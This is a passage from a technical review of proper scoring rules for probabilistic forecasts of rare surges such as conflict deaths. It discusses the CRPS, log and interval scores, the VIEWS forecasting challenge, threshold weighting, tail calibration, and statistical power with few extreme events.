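Hegre and colleagues illustrate the CRPS with two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, so F(k) is 0.9 for every k from 0 to 100. If no deaths occur, each of these 101 terms is 0.1², and the CRPS is 1.01. If 101 deaths occur, each term is 0.9², and the CRPS is 81.81. The second forecast gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. Its CRPS is 120 × 0.5², or 30, whether no deaths or 101 deaths occur.

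The first forecast has the better average score whenever fewer than about 36% of months have a surge of 101 deaths and the rest are quiet. If one month in ten has a surge, as the first forecast implies, it averages 9.09 and the second averages 30. The second looks better over one quiet month and one surge month, averaging 30 against 41.41, because half the months in that sample have a surge.

To see how much an honest warning is worth, suppose a surge of L events has a true probability p, and otherwise there are no events. A forecast that gives the surge a probability q has a CRPS of q²L in a quiet month and (1 − q)²L in a surge. Its expected CRPS is

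(1 − p)q²L + p(1 − q)²L = p(1 − p)L + (q − p)²L

An honest forecaster, who sets q = p, has an expected score of p(1 − p)L. Always forecasting zero gives an expected score of pL, so honesty improves the expected score by only the fraction p. With a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, the expected score is 9.9 for the honest forecast and 10 for the forecast of zero.

The CRPS is still a proper score, so forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. But the advantage over forecasting zero is so small that small errors can cancel it. When the true risk of a surge is 1%, a forecast of 2% has the same expected score as a forecast of zero, and a forecast of 3% has a worse one. Estimating such a small risk to within a factor of two takes many past surges, so a model that correctly identifies the high-risk places can still score worse than a forecast of zero.

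### Interval and log scores

The interval score uses only two quantiles of the forecast, the lower limit l and the upper limit u of an interval:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/a) × (distance from y to the interval, if y is outside it)

Here a is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. VIEWS used 90% intervals, so a is 0.1 and each death beyond a limit adds a 20-point penalty. Hegre and colleagues avoided wider intervals because teams could submit at most 1,000 random draws from a forecast, and their own simulations showed that 1,000 draws give poor estimates of more extreme quantiles.

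If a forecaster believes the chance of a surge is below 5% and expects zero events otherwise, the upper limit of their 90% interval should be zero. The interval score then can't distinguish their warning of a possible surge from a forecast of zero. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* explains that averaging interval scores over many levels approximates the CRPS. The COVID-19 forecast hubs used such an average.

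The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. It penalizes understated risks much more heavily than the CRPS does. If the true chance of a surge is 1% and the forecast says 0.1%, the expected log score is 25% worse than if the forecast had said 1%, while the expected CRPS is only 0.8% worse. A forecast that puts all its probability on zero deaths gets an infinite penalty if any death occurs.

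This severity also punishes forecasts that were close. If 101 deaths occur, the forecast that gave a 50% chance of 120 also gets an infinite penalty, because it gave 101 no probability. Even a good forecast made of 1,000 draws will give most large counts no probability, so it can get the same penalty.

VIEWS therefore grouped the counts into 11 bins: 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and so on, up to 1,001 or more. It then added one artificial draw to each bin. If n of a forecast's 1,000 draws are in the bin that contains the outcome, the adjusted log score is −log₂((n + 1)/1011), which cannot exceed 9.98. In each cell of this table, the first number is the score if no deaths occur and the second is the score if 101 occur:

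| Forecast | CRPS | 90% interval score | Adjusted log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% none, 10% 101 | 1.01 / 81.81 | 101 / 101 | 0.17 / 3.32 |
| 50% none, 50% 120 | 30 / 30 | 120 / 120 | 1.01 / 1.01 |
| Always zero | 0 / 101 | 0 / 2,020 | 0.01 / 9.98 |

If one month in ten has a surge, the first forecast beats the constant-zero forecast by 10% on the CRPS and by about 50% on the other two scores.

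The adjustment makes the log score slightly improper. A forecaster who believes that a surge has a 0.5% chance, and that there will otherwise be no deaths, gets the best expected score by giving the surge 4 of the 1,000 draws instead of 5. If the chance is 0.1%, the best number is zero, so the adjusted score doesn't reward reporting the smallest risks. The bins also discard information about the largest surges, since a forecast of 1,100 deaths scores as well as a forecast of 9,000 when 9,000 people die.

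### The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge

Thirteen teams entered the challenge with 24 contributions, including random forests, Markov models, neural networks and simple quantiles of past counts. They forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, either for countries worldwide, for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. They forecast each month from 2018 to 2023 using data up to October of the previous year. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025 before it happened, using data up to April 2024. The CRPS was the main score.

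VIEWS compared the entries with several baselines. One always forecast zero. Another put a Poisson distribution around the last observed count. A third, "conflictology", used a place's counts from the last 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. A fourth drew from the past 20 years of counts in all countries, so every country got nearly the same forecast. VIEWS added conflictology after the challenge had begun, and Hegre and colleagues credit one team, Drauz and Becker, with using it first.

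The table shows the average CRPS for countries:

| Year | All zeros | Last value | Last 12 months | All countries, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.13 | 20.17 | 14.48 | 23.58 |
| 2019 | 23.02 | 9.48 | 9.15 | 22.46 |
| 2020 | 32.04 | 23.70 | 21.34 | 31.42 |
| 2021 | 87.34 | 85.61 | 76.85 | 86.63 |
| 2022 | 120.97 | 131.02 | 124.00 | 120.25 |
| 2023 | 53.54 | 678.96 | 50.36 | 52.72 |
| All years | 56.84 | 158.16 | 49.36 | 56.17 |

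A forecast based on the last 12 months of counts beat a forecast of all zeros by only 13% on the CRPS, but by 59% on the adjusted log score (0.65 against 1.59). In 2022, the baseline that barely distinguishes one country from another had the best CRPS, but it did much worse than the 12-month forecast on the adjusted log score (1.15 against 0.69).

The last-value baseline has a poor average score because of 2023. Without that year, it would have averaged 54.0, slightly better than 57.5 for all zeros. Its average error in 2023 was 679. It must have forecast far too many deaths, because it repeated the counts of October 2022 in every month of 2023. Hegre and colleagues say that the baseline missed new wars in 2021 to 2023, but that can't explain its 2023 score. The CRPS of a zero forecast is the number of deaths, so countries averaged about 54 deaths a month that year, and forecasts that were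 too low could not have produced an average error of 679.

Grid-level results from Mittermaier and colleagues help locate the error. The largest absolute error in a set of forecasts is at least the mean squared error divided by the mean absolute error. For this baseline in 2023, that ratio is about 116,000 deaths, so at least one cell in Africa or the Middle East must have had roughly that many recorded deaths in October 2022. That cell was probably in Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray ended in early November.

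### Why zeros do so well in grid cells

At grid level, forecasting all zeros gave an average CRPS of 0.45 over the six years. Using the last 12 months of counts in the same cell as the forecast gave 0.51, and repeating the last value gave 2.15. Pooling the last 12 months of counts from a cell and its immediate neighbours also gave 0.45, which before rounding was less than 0.3% better than the all-zeros forecast.

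Scoring each cell separately favors the zero forecast, as does the rarity of deaths. Suppose 100 people die in one cell, but a forecaster predicted exactly 100 deaths in the next cell and none in this one. The forecast is wrong by 100 in both cells, for a total CRPS of 200, while a forecast of zero gets 100. A forecaster who gave each cell a 50% chance of 100 deaths would get 50. Near misses are therefore penalized less when forecasters express their uncertainty about location, but a confident forecast that is one cell off scores worse than a forecast of zero.

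In a 2024 draft of the challenge paper, Hegre and colleagues listed "nearness" in time and space among the qualities of a useful forecast. The published article leaves nearness out, and none of the three scores measures it between cells.

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) scores forecasts over larger zones as well as single cells. In one example on the Kenya–Somalia border, the VIEWS model forecast more than seven deaths over six months in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells had that many. Schincariol's model, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, forecast that many deaths in eight cells. Spreading forecast deaths over more cells may be a reasonable response to uncertainty about location, so the number of cells alone does not show which forecast was better.

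### Results for July 2024 to June 2025

PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that ran the challenge, published interim rankings in February 2025. Conflictology ranked above every entry for both countries and grid cells. The closest entries for countries were a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius, in which countries move between states of conflict, and a negative binomial model by Brandt. For grid cells, the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues came next.

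Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models finished first among all contributions at grid level. They do not say in the paper whether the models also overtook conflictology by the end of the year.

A committee of four forecasters and users was to judge the entries on qualities such as originality and reproducibility as well as on their scores. It planned to give the earlier years and the live year about equal weight. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report for 2025, describes a closing event for participants and refers readers to the leaderboard for results. Its summary of the challenge does not name a winner or report a verdict from the committee.

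### What a small gap in the CRPS means

Mittermaier and colleagues examined why the scores of different grid-level forecasts are so close. Their main model had a lower CRPS than all five baselines in each of the six earlier years, but most gaps were tiny:

| Year | All zeros | Tree-based model | Gap | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1300 | 0.0144 | 10.0 |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1010 | 0.0144 | 12.5 |
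| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1180 | 0.0139 | 10.5 |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9246 | 0.0152 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1274 | 0.0101 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2147 | 0.0089 | 4.0 |

Across the six years, the correlation between the model's average CRPS and the total number of deaths was 0.99998. A worse CRPS in 2022 than in 2019 therefore mostly reflects the higher number of deaths and is almost no evidence that the model got worse.

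A single cell in a single month can dominate a year's score. The October 2022 cell had about two-thirds of that year's deaths in the whole grid. If a forecaster had given that cell a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths, the average CRPS for 2022 would have fallen by about 0.013. That is more than the tree-based model's lead over the all-zeros forecast across 157,320 cell-months.

To test how much a small difference in CRPS matters, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated a year of deaths with realistic numbers of zeros and no count above roughly 1,000. They started with nearly perfect forecasts, which were Poisson distributions centred on the true counts. They then misplaced some of the warnings by swapping forecasts for violent cell-months with zero forecasts for quiet ones. Misplacing 10% of the warnings raised the CRPS by 0.018 when the share of zeros matched 2018 and by 0.027 when it matched 2023.

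Their models beat the best baseline by an average of 0.007, which by this measure is equivalent to placing about 3% or 4% more of the warnings correctly. When they also added large random errors to the forecast sizes, misplaced warnings changed the score less than half as much, so the same gap would represent a bigger difference in accuracy.

The simulation shows that a gap of 0.007 can be important. Mittermaier and colleagues also conclude from the simulation that their lead is not random variation, but this doesn't follow, because they did not measure how much the gap would vary if violence had happened to occur in different places. Winning in all six years is better evidence, though still imperfect, because the teams submitted their final forecasts for those years in June 2024, when the outcomes were already known.

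Comparing ranks instead of average scores creates a different problem. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their model and the five baselines by CRPS within each country and averaged the ranks. The baseline that always predicts zero came first, and their model came fifth. Their model always gives violence a small chance, so it ranks last in every peaceful country, however small the penalty. It came first among country-years with violence, but selecting cases by their outcome favours models that exaggerate risks.

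Their log scores exaggerate the model's advantage over conflictology. They give conflictology an adjusted log score of 0.86 for 2018, whereas Hegre and colleagues give it 0.08. The difference probably comes from the artificial draws. Conflictology has only 12 draws, so adding one to each of the 11 bins moves 43% of the probability away from zero in a cell that had no deaths all year. Hegre and colleagues first expand short forecasts to 1,000 draws, which makes the adjustment negligible. The tree-based model's score of 0.068 is only slightly better than 0.08.

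### Raw counts or logged counts

The first VIEWS competition scored log(1 + deaths), and the second returned to raw counts. Hegre and colleagues justify the change by arguing that adding 1 is arbitrary and that this choice matters when most counts are zero. They also expect raw counts to reward models that forecast more than zero.

The second reason is sound for single-number forecasts, because squared error on the log scale favours numbers far below the mean. It is weaker for the distributions in this challenge, because the CRPS rewards the honest distribution on both scales. Taking logs only replaces L with log(1 + L) in the formulas above, so the honest distribution still improves on an all-zero forecast by the fraction p.

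The choice of scale affects how much weight each place and period gets. Bosse and colleagues argue for also scoring logged counts, because raw scores depend heavily on outbreak size. Suppose a hospital's admissions rise from 100 one week to 200 the next. A forecast of 100 is too low by 100 and a forecast of 400 is too high by 200, although both are wrong by a factor of two. Raw scores therefore penalize underestimating growth less than overestimating it by the same factor. On the log scale, the two errors are equal.

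Bosse and colleagues compared the raw and log scales on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths by seven models in 32 European locations, from March 2021 to December 2022. Forecasts that predicted further growth after a peak worsened the average score most on the raw scale, while missed upswings from low levels mattered more on the log scale. The models' average rankings differed between the scales, but the ensemble of all models came first on both. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, a forecast ten times as high had a raw score about 7.5 times as high, whereas scores on the log scale hardly depended on the level.

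Zeros make the log scale harder to use for conflict, because a constant a has to be added to each count before taking the log. With log(y + a), the gap between no deaths and one death is 0.69 if a is 1, about 0.10 if a is 10 and 6.9 if a is 0.001. A small a makes the score depend mostly on whether a place has any deaths, and a very large a makes it behave much like a score on the raw counts. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting how much each place contributes to the score under several values of a and choosing the value that matches the user's priorities.

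Forecasters should take the logarithm of the counts before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the scores afterwards makes them improper. A forecast of zero has a CRPS of 0 in a month without events, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one such month would give that forecast an unbeatable average score.

The scale used to compute CRPS can strongly affect how much an error in a large conflict outweighs useful warnings elsewhere. In the data from *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Ukraine has about 4,760 deaths a month, so a single-number forecast that is 10% too low has a CRPS of 476. Replacing a forecast of zero elsewhere with a calibrated 1% chance of 1,000 deaths improves the expected CRPS by 0.1. Offsetting one month's error in Ukraine would therefore take 4,760 such warnings on the count scale, but about 150 on the log scale.

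Raw counts make sense for a user who must divide aid among ongoing wars, since an error of 476 deaths is large for that purpose. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument for epidemics, that large outbreaks deserve more weight because they matter most for public health. Logged counts are more informative for early warning in quiet places, though even with logged counts the score depends far more on known wars than on new ones.

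## Judging forecasts of extremes without rewarding false alarms

If quiet months and known wars dominate the average score, scoring only the surges is a poor remedy, because a forecaster who always predicts disaster does well on such a test. There are sound ways to give extremes more weight, though each has limits.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. It arises because people tend to judge forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

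The earlier example of ideal forecasts that account for a third of the variance comes from their simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a signal, which the perfect forecaster knew, and unpredictable noise. A second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. A third knew the signal but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
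|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution only | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Biased upwards by 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The biased forecaster is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06, while the perfect forecasts for them average 0.69, which is 1.37 too low, and the biased forecasts average 3.19, which is 1.13 too high. The ranking also reverses when the forecasters issue whole distributions and are scored with the CRPS.

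When the signal was strong enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the largest outcomes. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as the outbreak of war in a peaceful country.

This problem also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For the current quarter, a model whose parameters could change over time scored better than a simpler model with fixed parameters, with a CRPS of 0.143 against 0.167. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model seemed better, at 0.214 against 0.236. In those quarters, all four models also seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

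### Why weights on outcomes distort a score

Scoring only the surges is an extreme case of multiplying each score by a weight that depends on the outcome. Let g(y) be the true probability of y events, S a proper score and w(y) the weight. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

Σ g(y) w(y) S(F, y)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected unweighted score of F in an imaginary world where the probability of y events is

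h(y) = w(y) g(y) / Σ w(z) g(z)

Because S is proper, the forecaster does best on average by reporting h, even though the true distribution is g. If a surge has a 10% chance and is weighted nine times as heavily in the score as a quiet month, the forecaster does best by reporting a 50% chance. If quiet months get no weight at all, the forecaster does best by reporting that a surge is certain. Duplicating surges in the training data biases a model in the same way.

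Grouping cases by forecast avoids this distortion because the forecast is fixed before anyone knows the outcome. In the simulation, outcomes average 0.5 both when the biased forecaster predicts 3 and when the perfect forecaster predicts 0.5, so the bias is obvious.

Comparing two forecasters only on cases with high forecasts is riskier, because the forecasters can influence which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency testing whether its system B beats its system A in heavy rain. If the agency checks only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the test by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. If it checks the hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can forecast 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than A's forecast.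 Grouping all forecasts is safer, as is selecting cases by information that neither forecaster controls, such as whether fighting has begun in a neighbouring district.

### Putting the weights on thresholds

The CRPS for counts is a sum over k, and each term is a proper score for the answer to one question: will there be more than k events? Multiplying the terms by weights chosen in advance leaves the sum proper. This gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

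Σ w(k) (F(k) − I(y ≤ k))²

As in the plain CRPS, F(k) is the forecast probability of k or fewer events. The weight depends on the question, not the outcome, so a false alarm in a quiet month still worsens the score.

Suppose 45% of months in a district have no events, 45% have 8, and 10% have 30. One forecaster issues exactly these probabilities every month. A second always knows whether an ordinary month will have 0 or 8 events but gives surges no probability. A third, the alarmist, always gives a 50% chance of 30 events and a 25% chance each of 0 and 8. The weights in the last column are 1 for k of 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

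| Forecaster | CRPS, surge months only | CRPS, all months | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the surge risk | 19.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Exact about ordinary months, rules out surges | 26.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Alarmist | 6.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 |

A different forecaster comes first in each column. In the last column, only the 20 terms from k = 10 to k = 29 count. For the forecaster who is right about the surge risk, F(k) is 0.9 in all of them. That forecaster scores 20 × 0.1², or 0.2, in an ordinary month and 20 × 0.9², or 16.2, in a surge, so the expected score is 1.8.

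An honest forecaster scores only 10% better than one who rules out surges, and this margin equals the chance of a surge. The same is true under the plain CRPS when the alternative to a surge is no events. Threshold weights remove the influence of ordinary counts, but an honest warning of a very rare surge still improves the score very little.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct ranking. With weight only above the threshold for the largest 5%, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run distribution 0.019 and the biased forecaster 0.575. The weighted score also put the more flexible inflation model back ahead, with 0.018 against 0.026. When the weight is zero below a threshold, differences between forecasts there don't affect the score, so Lerch and colleagues also used weights that rise gradually.

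The log score has a similar variant, the censored log score, which treats all counts up to a threshold r as a single outcome:

- if y is above r, the score is −log P(Y = y);
- if y is at most r, the score is −log P(Y ≤ r).

In the example with r = 10, the average score (using natural logarithms) is 0.33 for the forecaster who is right about the surge risk and 0.69 for the alarmist. The forecaster who rules out surges gets an infinite penalty when the first surge occurs. Without the rule for ordinary months, the score would count only surges and would again reward the alarmist. In the simulation, the censored log score separated the perfect forecaster from the long-run distribution more clearly than the threshold-weighted CRPS (0.164 against 0.204).

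### Scoring single numbers

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes when forecasters issue only a single number. Taggart found one by splitting the squared error at a threshold a into a lower and an upper part. For both parts, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their mean. The upper part is

| | Outcome y below a | Outcome y at or above a |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast x below a | 0 | (y − a)² |
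| Forecast x at or above a | (x − y)² − (a − y)² | (x − y)² |

Suppose a is 10 and a place is equally likely to have 0 or 30 events, so the mean is 15. The expected upper part is 175 for a forecast of 15, 200 for any forecast up to 10, and 400 for a forecast of 30. Lower is better, so forecasting the mean scores better than forecasting 10 or fewer events or forecasting 30.

If the chance of 30 events is only 10%, the mean is 3, and every forecast up to 10 has the same expected score of 40. The upper part therefore gives the correct forecast the same expected score as a forecast of zero. This is because, in Taggart's interpretation, the score measures the losses of users who act when the forecast exceeds some level above a, and none of these users would act on a forecast of 3 or 0. A mean forecast with this score is therefore of little use for early warning in quiet places unless a is very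 low.

One can score quantile forecasts similarly by replacing every forecast and outcome below the threshold a with a, then applying the usual pinball loss. A high quantile can exceed the threshold even when the mean does not.

### Whether weighted scores detect the better forecaster

A score that concentrates on extremes can be worse than the plain log score at detecting which forecaster is right about them. Lerch and colleagues showed this with simulated data from a normal distribution. One forecast was the true distribution, and the other had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. When they applied a standard significance test to the difference in average scores, the plain log score identified the better forecast much more often than the weighted scores did at extreme thresholds.

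The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this. When one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the data. The difference in total log scores is the logarithm of that ratio, while a weighted score discards part of the evidence.

The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are. Lerch and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 100 observations per test, using a normal distribution, a distribution with a heavier upper tail, and an equal mixture of the two. When the data were normal, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score more often correctly ranked the mixture above the heavy-tailed forecast as the threshold rose. When the data had the heavy tail, a higher threshold led these scores to wrongly rank the normal forecast above the mixture more often. The plain CRPS did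 better than the plain log score in that case.

The weighted scores failed because most samples contained no outcome above a very high threshold. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecast put above the threshold, and the forecast that put less there scores better. Suppose the true chance of a surge is 2% a month. There is a 36% chance of no surge in 50 months, and in that case a forecaster who said 0.5% scores better than one who said 2%. Very high thresholds can therefore favour forecasters who understate the risk. It makes sense to test for an overall difference with a plain score, and to use weighted scores at moderate thresholds to see where the difference comes from.

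### Calibration in the tail

The forecaster with the best score may still misjudge surges badly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* therefore proposes two checks above a high threshold t. The first is whether outcomes exceed t as often as forecast:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast chances of exceeding t)

This ratio should be close to 1, and a higher value means that the forecasts understated the risk.

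The other check concerns the sizes of the outcomes above t. For each of them, one calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The value z is the share of the forecast probability above t that lies at or below the outcome. If the forecast distributions are right, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light.

A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. One who understates the chance of every count above t by the same factor fails on occurrence but passes on size. The opposite can happen when forecasts have the right long-run distribution but are unrelated to current conditions. The total number of exceedances is then right, but most occur in dangerous conditions that the forecaster missed, so they are much larger than forecast.

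Counts need a small change, because z can take only a few values when outcomes are whole numbers. The remedy is a randomised probability integral transform. One draws a random number V between 0 and 1 for each outcome above t and calculates

z = (F(y − 1) + V × P(Y = y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose t is 10 and the forecast gives a 2% chance of 11 events, 1% of 12, 1% of 13 and no chance of more. If 12 events occur, z is a random number between 0.50 and 0.75. Given that the count exceeds 10, the forecast chance of 12 is one in four, so 12 gets a quarter of the range from 0 to 1. If the forecast is right, the values of z are again evenly spread. With few surges, one should repeat the random draws to check that the result doesn't depend on them. The occurrence ratio needs no change.

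*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* applies the checks to about 81,500 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. It compares two statistical corrections of the same weather model. The one based on a logistic distribution had a CRPS only about 1% better, and its tail was far too light. The other, based on a distribution from extreme value theory, did much better in the tail, so choosing by CRPS would have favored the less reliable forecasts of heavy rain.

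Even the better correction failed some tests. At 5 and 10 mm, a test of the sizes gave p-values of 0.00 and 0.01, and at 15 mm a test of the occurrence ratio gave 0.04. These tests treat all cases as independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence against the forecasts.

As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster who issues the correct long-run distribution every day passes these checks. Repeating the checks within groups defined by information known in advance makes them more demanding. In conflict data, for example, the groups could be places with and without recent fighting.

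### What average scores cannot show

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper score, weighted or not, can reliably show whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. For any true distribution, a forecast with a much heavier tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The proof considers a forecaster who reports the mixture (1 − λ)G + λH, where G is the true distribution and H has a heavier tail. For any λ above zero, H eventually dominates the mixture's tail, but as λ approaches zero, the expected score approaches that of a forecaster who reports G.

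If the true distribution is G and a forecaster reports the mixture (1 − λ)G + λH, the expected CRPS worsens by λ² times the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative probabilities of G and H. Suppose G is a negative binomial with a mean of 5 and α = 2, for which the chance of 500 or more events is about 2 in 10^22. The forecaster mixes in 0.1% of an H in which the chance of more than k events is (1 + k/10)^(−2). The forecast chance of 500 or more events rises to about 1 in 2.6 million, but the expected CRPS, about 3.3, worsens by less than a millionth, and the expected log score worsens by at most about 0.001.

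Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no score can reward forecasters for correctly reporting a tail index such as ξ as a single number. Mixing a distribution with ξ = 0.2 and one with ξ = 0.8 gives ξ = 0.8, whatever the proportions. If the true ξ always had the best expected score, a report of 0.2 would score better under the first distribution and a report of 0.8 under the second. The expected scores change gradually with the proportions, so the two reports would tie for some mixture. But the true value for that mixture is 0.8, so a report of 0.8 should score better than one of 0.2, which contradicts the tie.

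*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* extends the result by showing that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem, and recommends calibration checks instead. These checks can reveal a tail that is too light or too heavy at the thresholds tested, but no finite record can show what happens far beyond its largest observation.

The problem is smaller in practice than the theorem may suggest. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users seldom need ξ itself, but rather something like a high quantile or the average loss beyond it. Suitable scores exist for quantiles, and for the average loss if the forecaster reports the quantile with it. The theorem means that two forecasts with nearly equal scores can still disagree enormously about events larger than any on record, not that scores miss every error in the tail.

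### Scoring only the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the limit by scoring a distribution of ratios instead. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest. If the data have a power-law tail, the chance that such a ratio exceeds x is approximately x^(−1/ξ). They then score the distribution given by each candidate value of ξ against the observed ratios.

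Suppose the five largest monthly counts are 400, 200, 150, 120 and 100. Dividing the first four by 100 gives ratios of 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. The ξ with the best average log score is the mean of the ratios' natural logarithms, 0.67. This is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate in extreme value theory. The average log score is 1.26 for ξ = 0.67, 1.31 for ξ = 0.5 and 1.33 for ξ = 1, so these four ratios give little basis for choosing among the three values.

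Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that their scores converge to the correct values as the sample grows, provided k also grows but shrinks toward zero as a share of the sample. They compared candidate ξ values of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 in simulations where the true value was 1. With 1,000 observations, the method did not reliably choose the right one. With 100,000, it was always right for one type of distribution, but for another it was reliable only when they used a small share of the largest values.

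They also applied the method to 1,340 car injury claims. Values of 0.8 and 1 tied for first, although the average claim would be finite for 0.8 and infinite for 1.

The method works around the theorem, but it only ranks assumptions about ξ and doesn't assess the rest of a forecast, including when surges will occur. A forecaster who mixed in 0.1% of a heavier tail would be judged entirely on that 0.1%. The theory also assumes independent observations from a single distribution. The method still worked in simulations where the scale varied, but bursts also violate the independence assumption, since the largest weekly counts often come from the same few episodes.

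### Training models to forecast extremes

Modellers can also train on these measures. With enough data and a model that could represent the true distribution, training on any strictly proper score would recover that distribution. Otherwise, the choice of score determines which errors the model makes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* cites earlier work by Wessel and colleagues, who trained weather models on weighted scores. Their forecasts improved in the region of interest but got worse overall.

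*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (June 2025) compares two additions to the ordinary CRPS in training, the threshold-weighted CRPS and a penalty for tail miscalibration that combines the occurrence ratio and the values of z. The data were three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded the threshold of 12.5 metres per second.

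The comparison covers a linear model, a neural network that forecasts the same type of distribution, and a generative network that produces random draws. The table shows the percentage improvement on new data over training with the CRPS alone, with negative numbers meaning worse performance. The results for the two networks are averages of 100 training runs.

| Model and addition | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
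|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.1 | −14 | 45 |
| Linear: tail penalty | −4.8 | −1.2 | −187 | 65 |
| Neural network: weighted CRPS | −0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 49 |
| Neural network: tail penalty | −0.1 | −0.7 | −16 | 2 |
| Generative network: weighted CRPS | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 49 |
| Generative network: tail penalty | −1.0 | −2.0 | −42 | 57 |

The weighted CRPS offers the better trade-off. It improved tail calibration by almost half in all three models, with little loss elsewhere. The tail penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the models, but it made the forecasts less accurate even on the threshold-weighted CRPS. The linear model's 187% loss in overall calibration is large in relative terms because the model was well calibrated to begin with. In absolute terms, the loss was smaller than the model's gain in tail calibration.

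The 100 neural networks trained on the CRPS alone differed only because of randomness in training. They had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were fairly well calibrated in the tail and others were far off. If a modeller trains one network and checks only its CRPS, the quality of its forecasts of extremes therefore depends largely on chance. Both additions made the networks more alike in the tail.

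Surprisingly, the tail penalty improved the neural network's tail calibration by only 2%, while the weighted CRPS improved it by 49%. Training directly on a measure is not always the best way to improve it. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, on various proper scores, and the model trained on a given score often did not rank first on that score. A version trained on a relative of the CRPS that gives large errors less weight was among the best on every member of that family of scores. Modellers should therefore try several training scores and compare the results on separate data, using a measure chosen in advance.

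None of these experiments used event counts. Wind speeds vary far less than conflict deaths, and the threshold of 12.5 metres per second left many exceedances to learn from. In the VIEWS grid data, 99% of cell-months are zero, so even a threshold of one death would leave a smaller share of observations above it. A tail penalty would then depend on a few episodes, and a model could reduce the penalty by fitting the sizes of those particular episodes.

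## Testing forecasts when surges are few

Most test periods contain only a few surges, so even a well-chosen score may be based on little evidence. Evaluators need to know how much they can conclude from so few surges, and they should set the rules of the test before they know when and where the surges occur.

### How many weeks a test needs

Suppose a forecaster issues a 97.5% quantile every week for 50 weeks. If the quantiles are right, counts exceed them 1.25 times on average, and there is a 28% chance that no count does. If counts exceed them 5% of the time, twice as often as they should, there is still an 8% chance that no count does in the 50 weeks.

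A simple test rejects the forecasts if there are too many exceedances. In the table below, the test uses exact binomial probabilities and has at most a 5% chance of rejecting correct forecasts. The last column gives the chance that it rejects forecasts whose true exceedance rate is 5%.

| Independent weeks | Expected exceedances if correct | Exceedances needed to reject | Chance of detecting a 5% rate |
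|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 4 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6 | 38% |
| 300 | 7.5 | 13 | 74% |
| 340 | 8.5 | 14 | 81% |

With one year of weekly forecasts, the test has about a one in four chance of detecting the fault. Raising that chance to 80% takes about six and a half years of forecasts.

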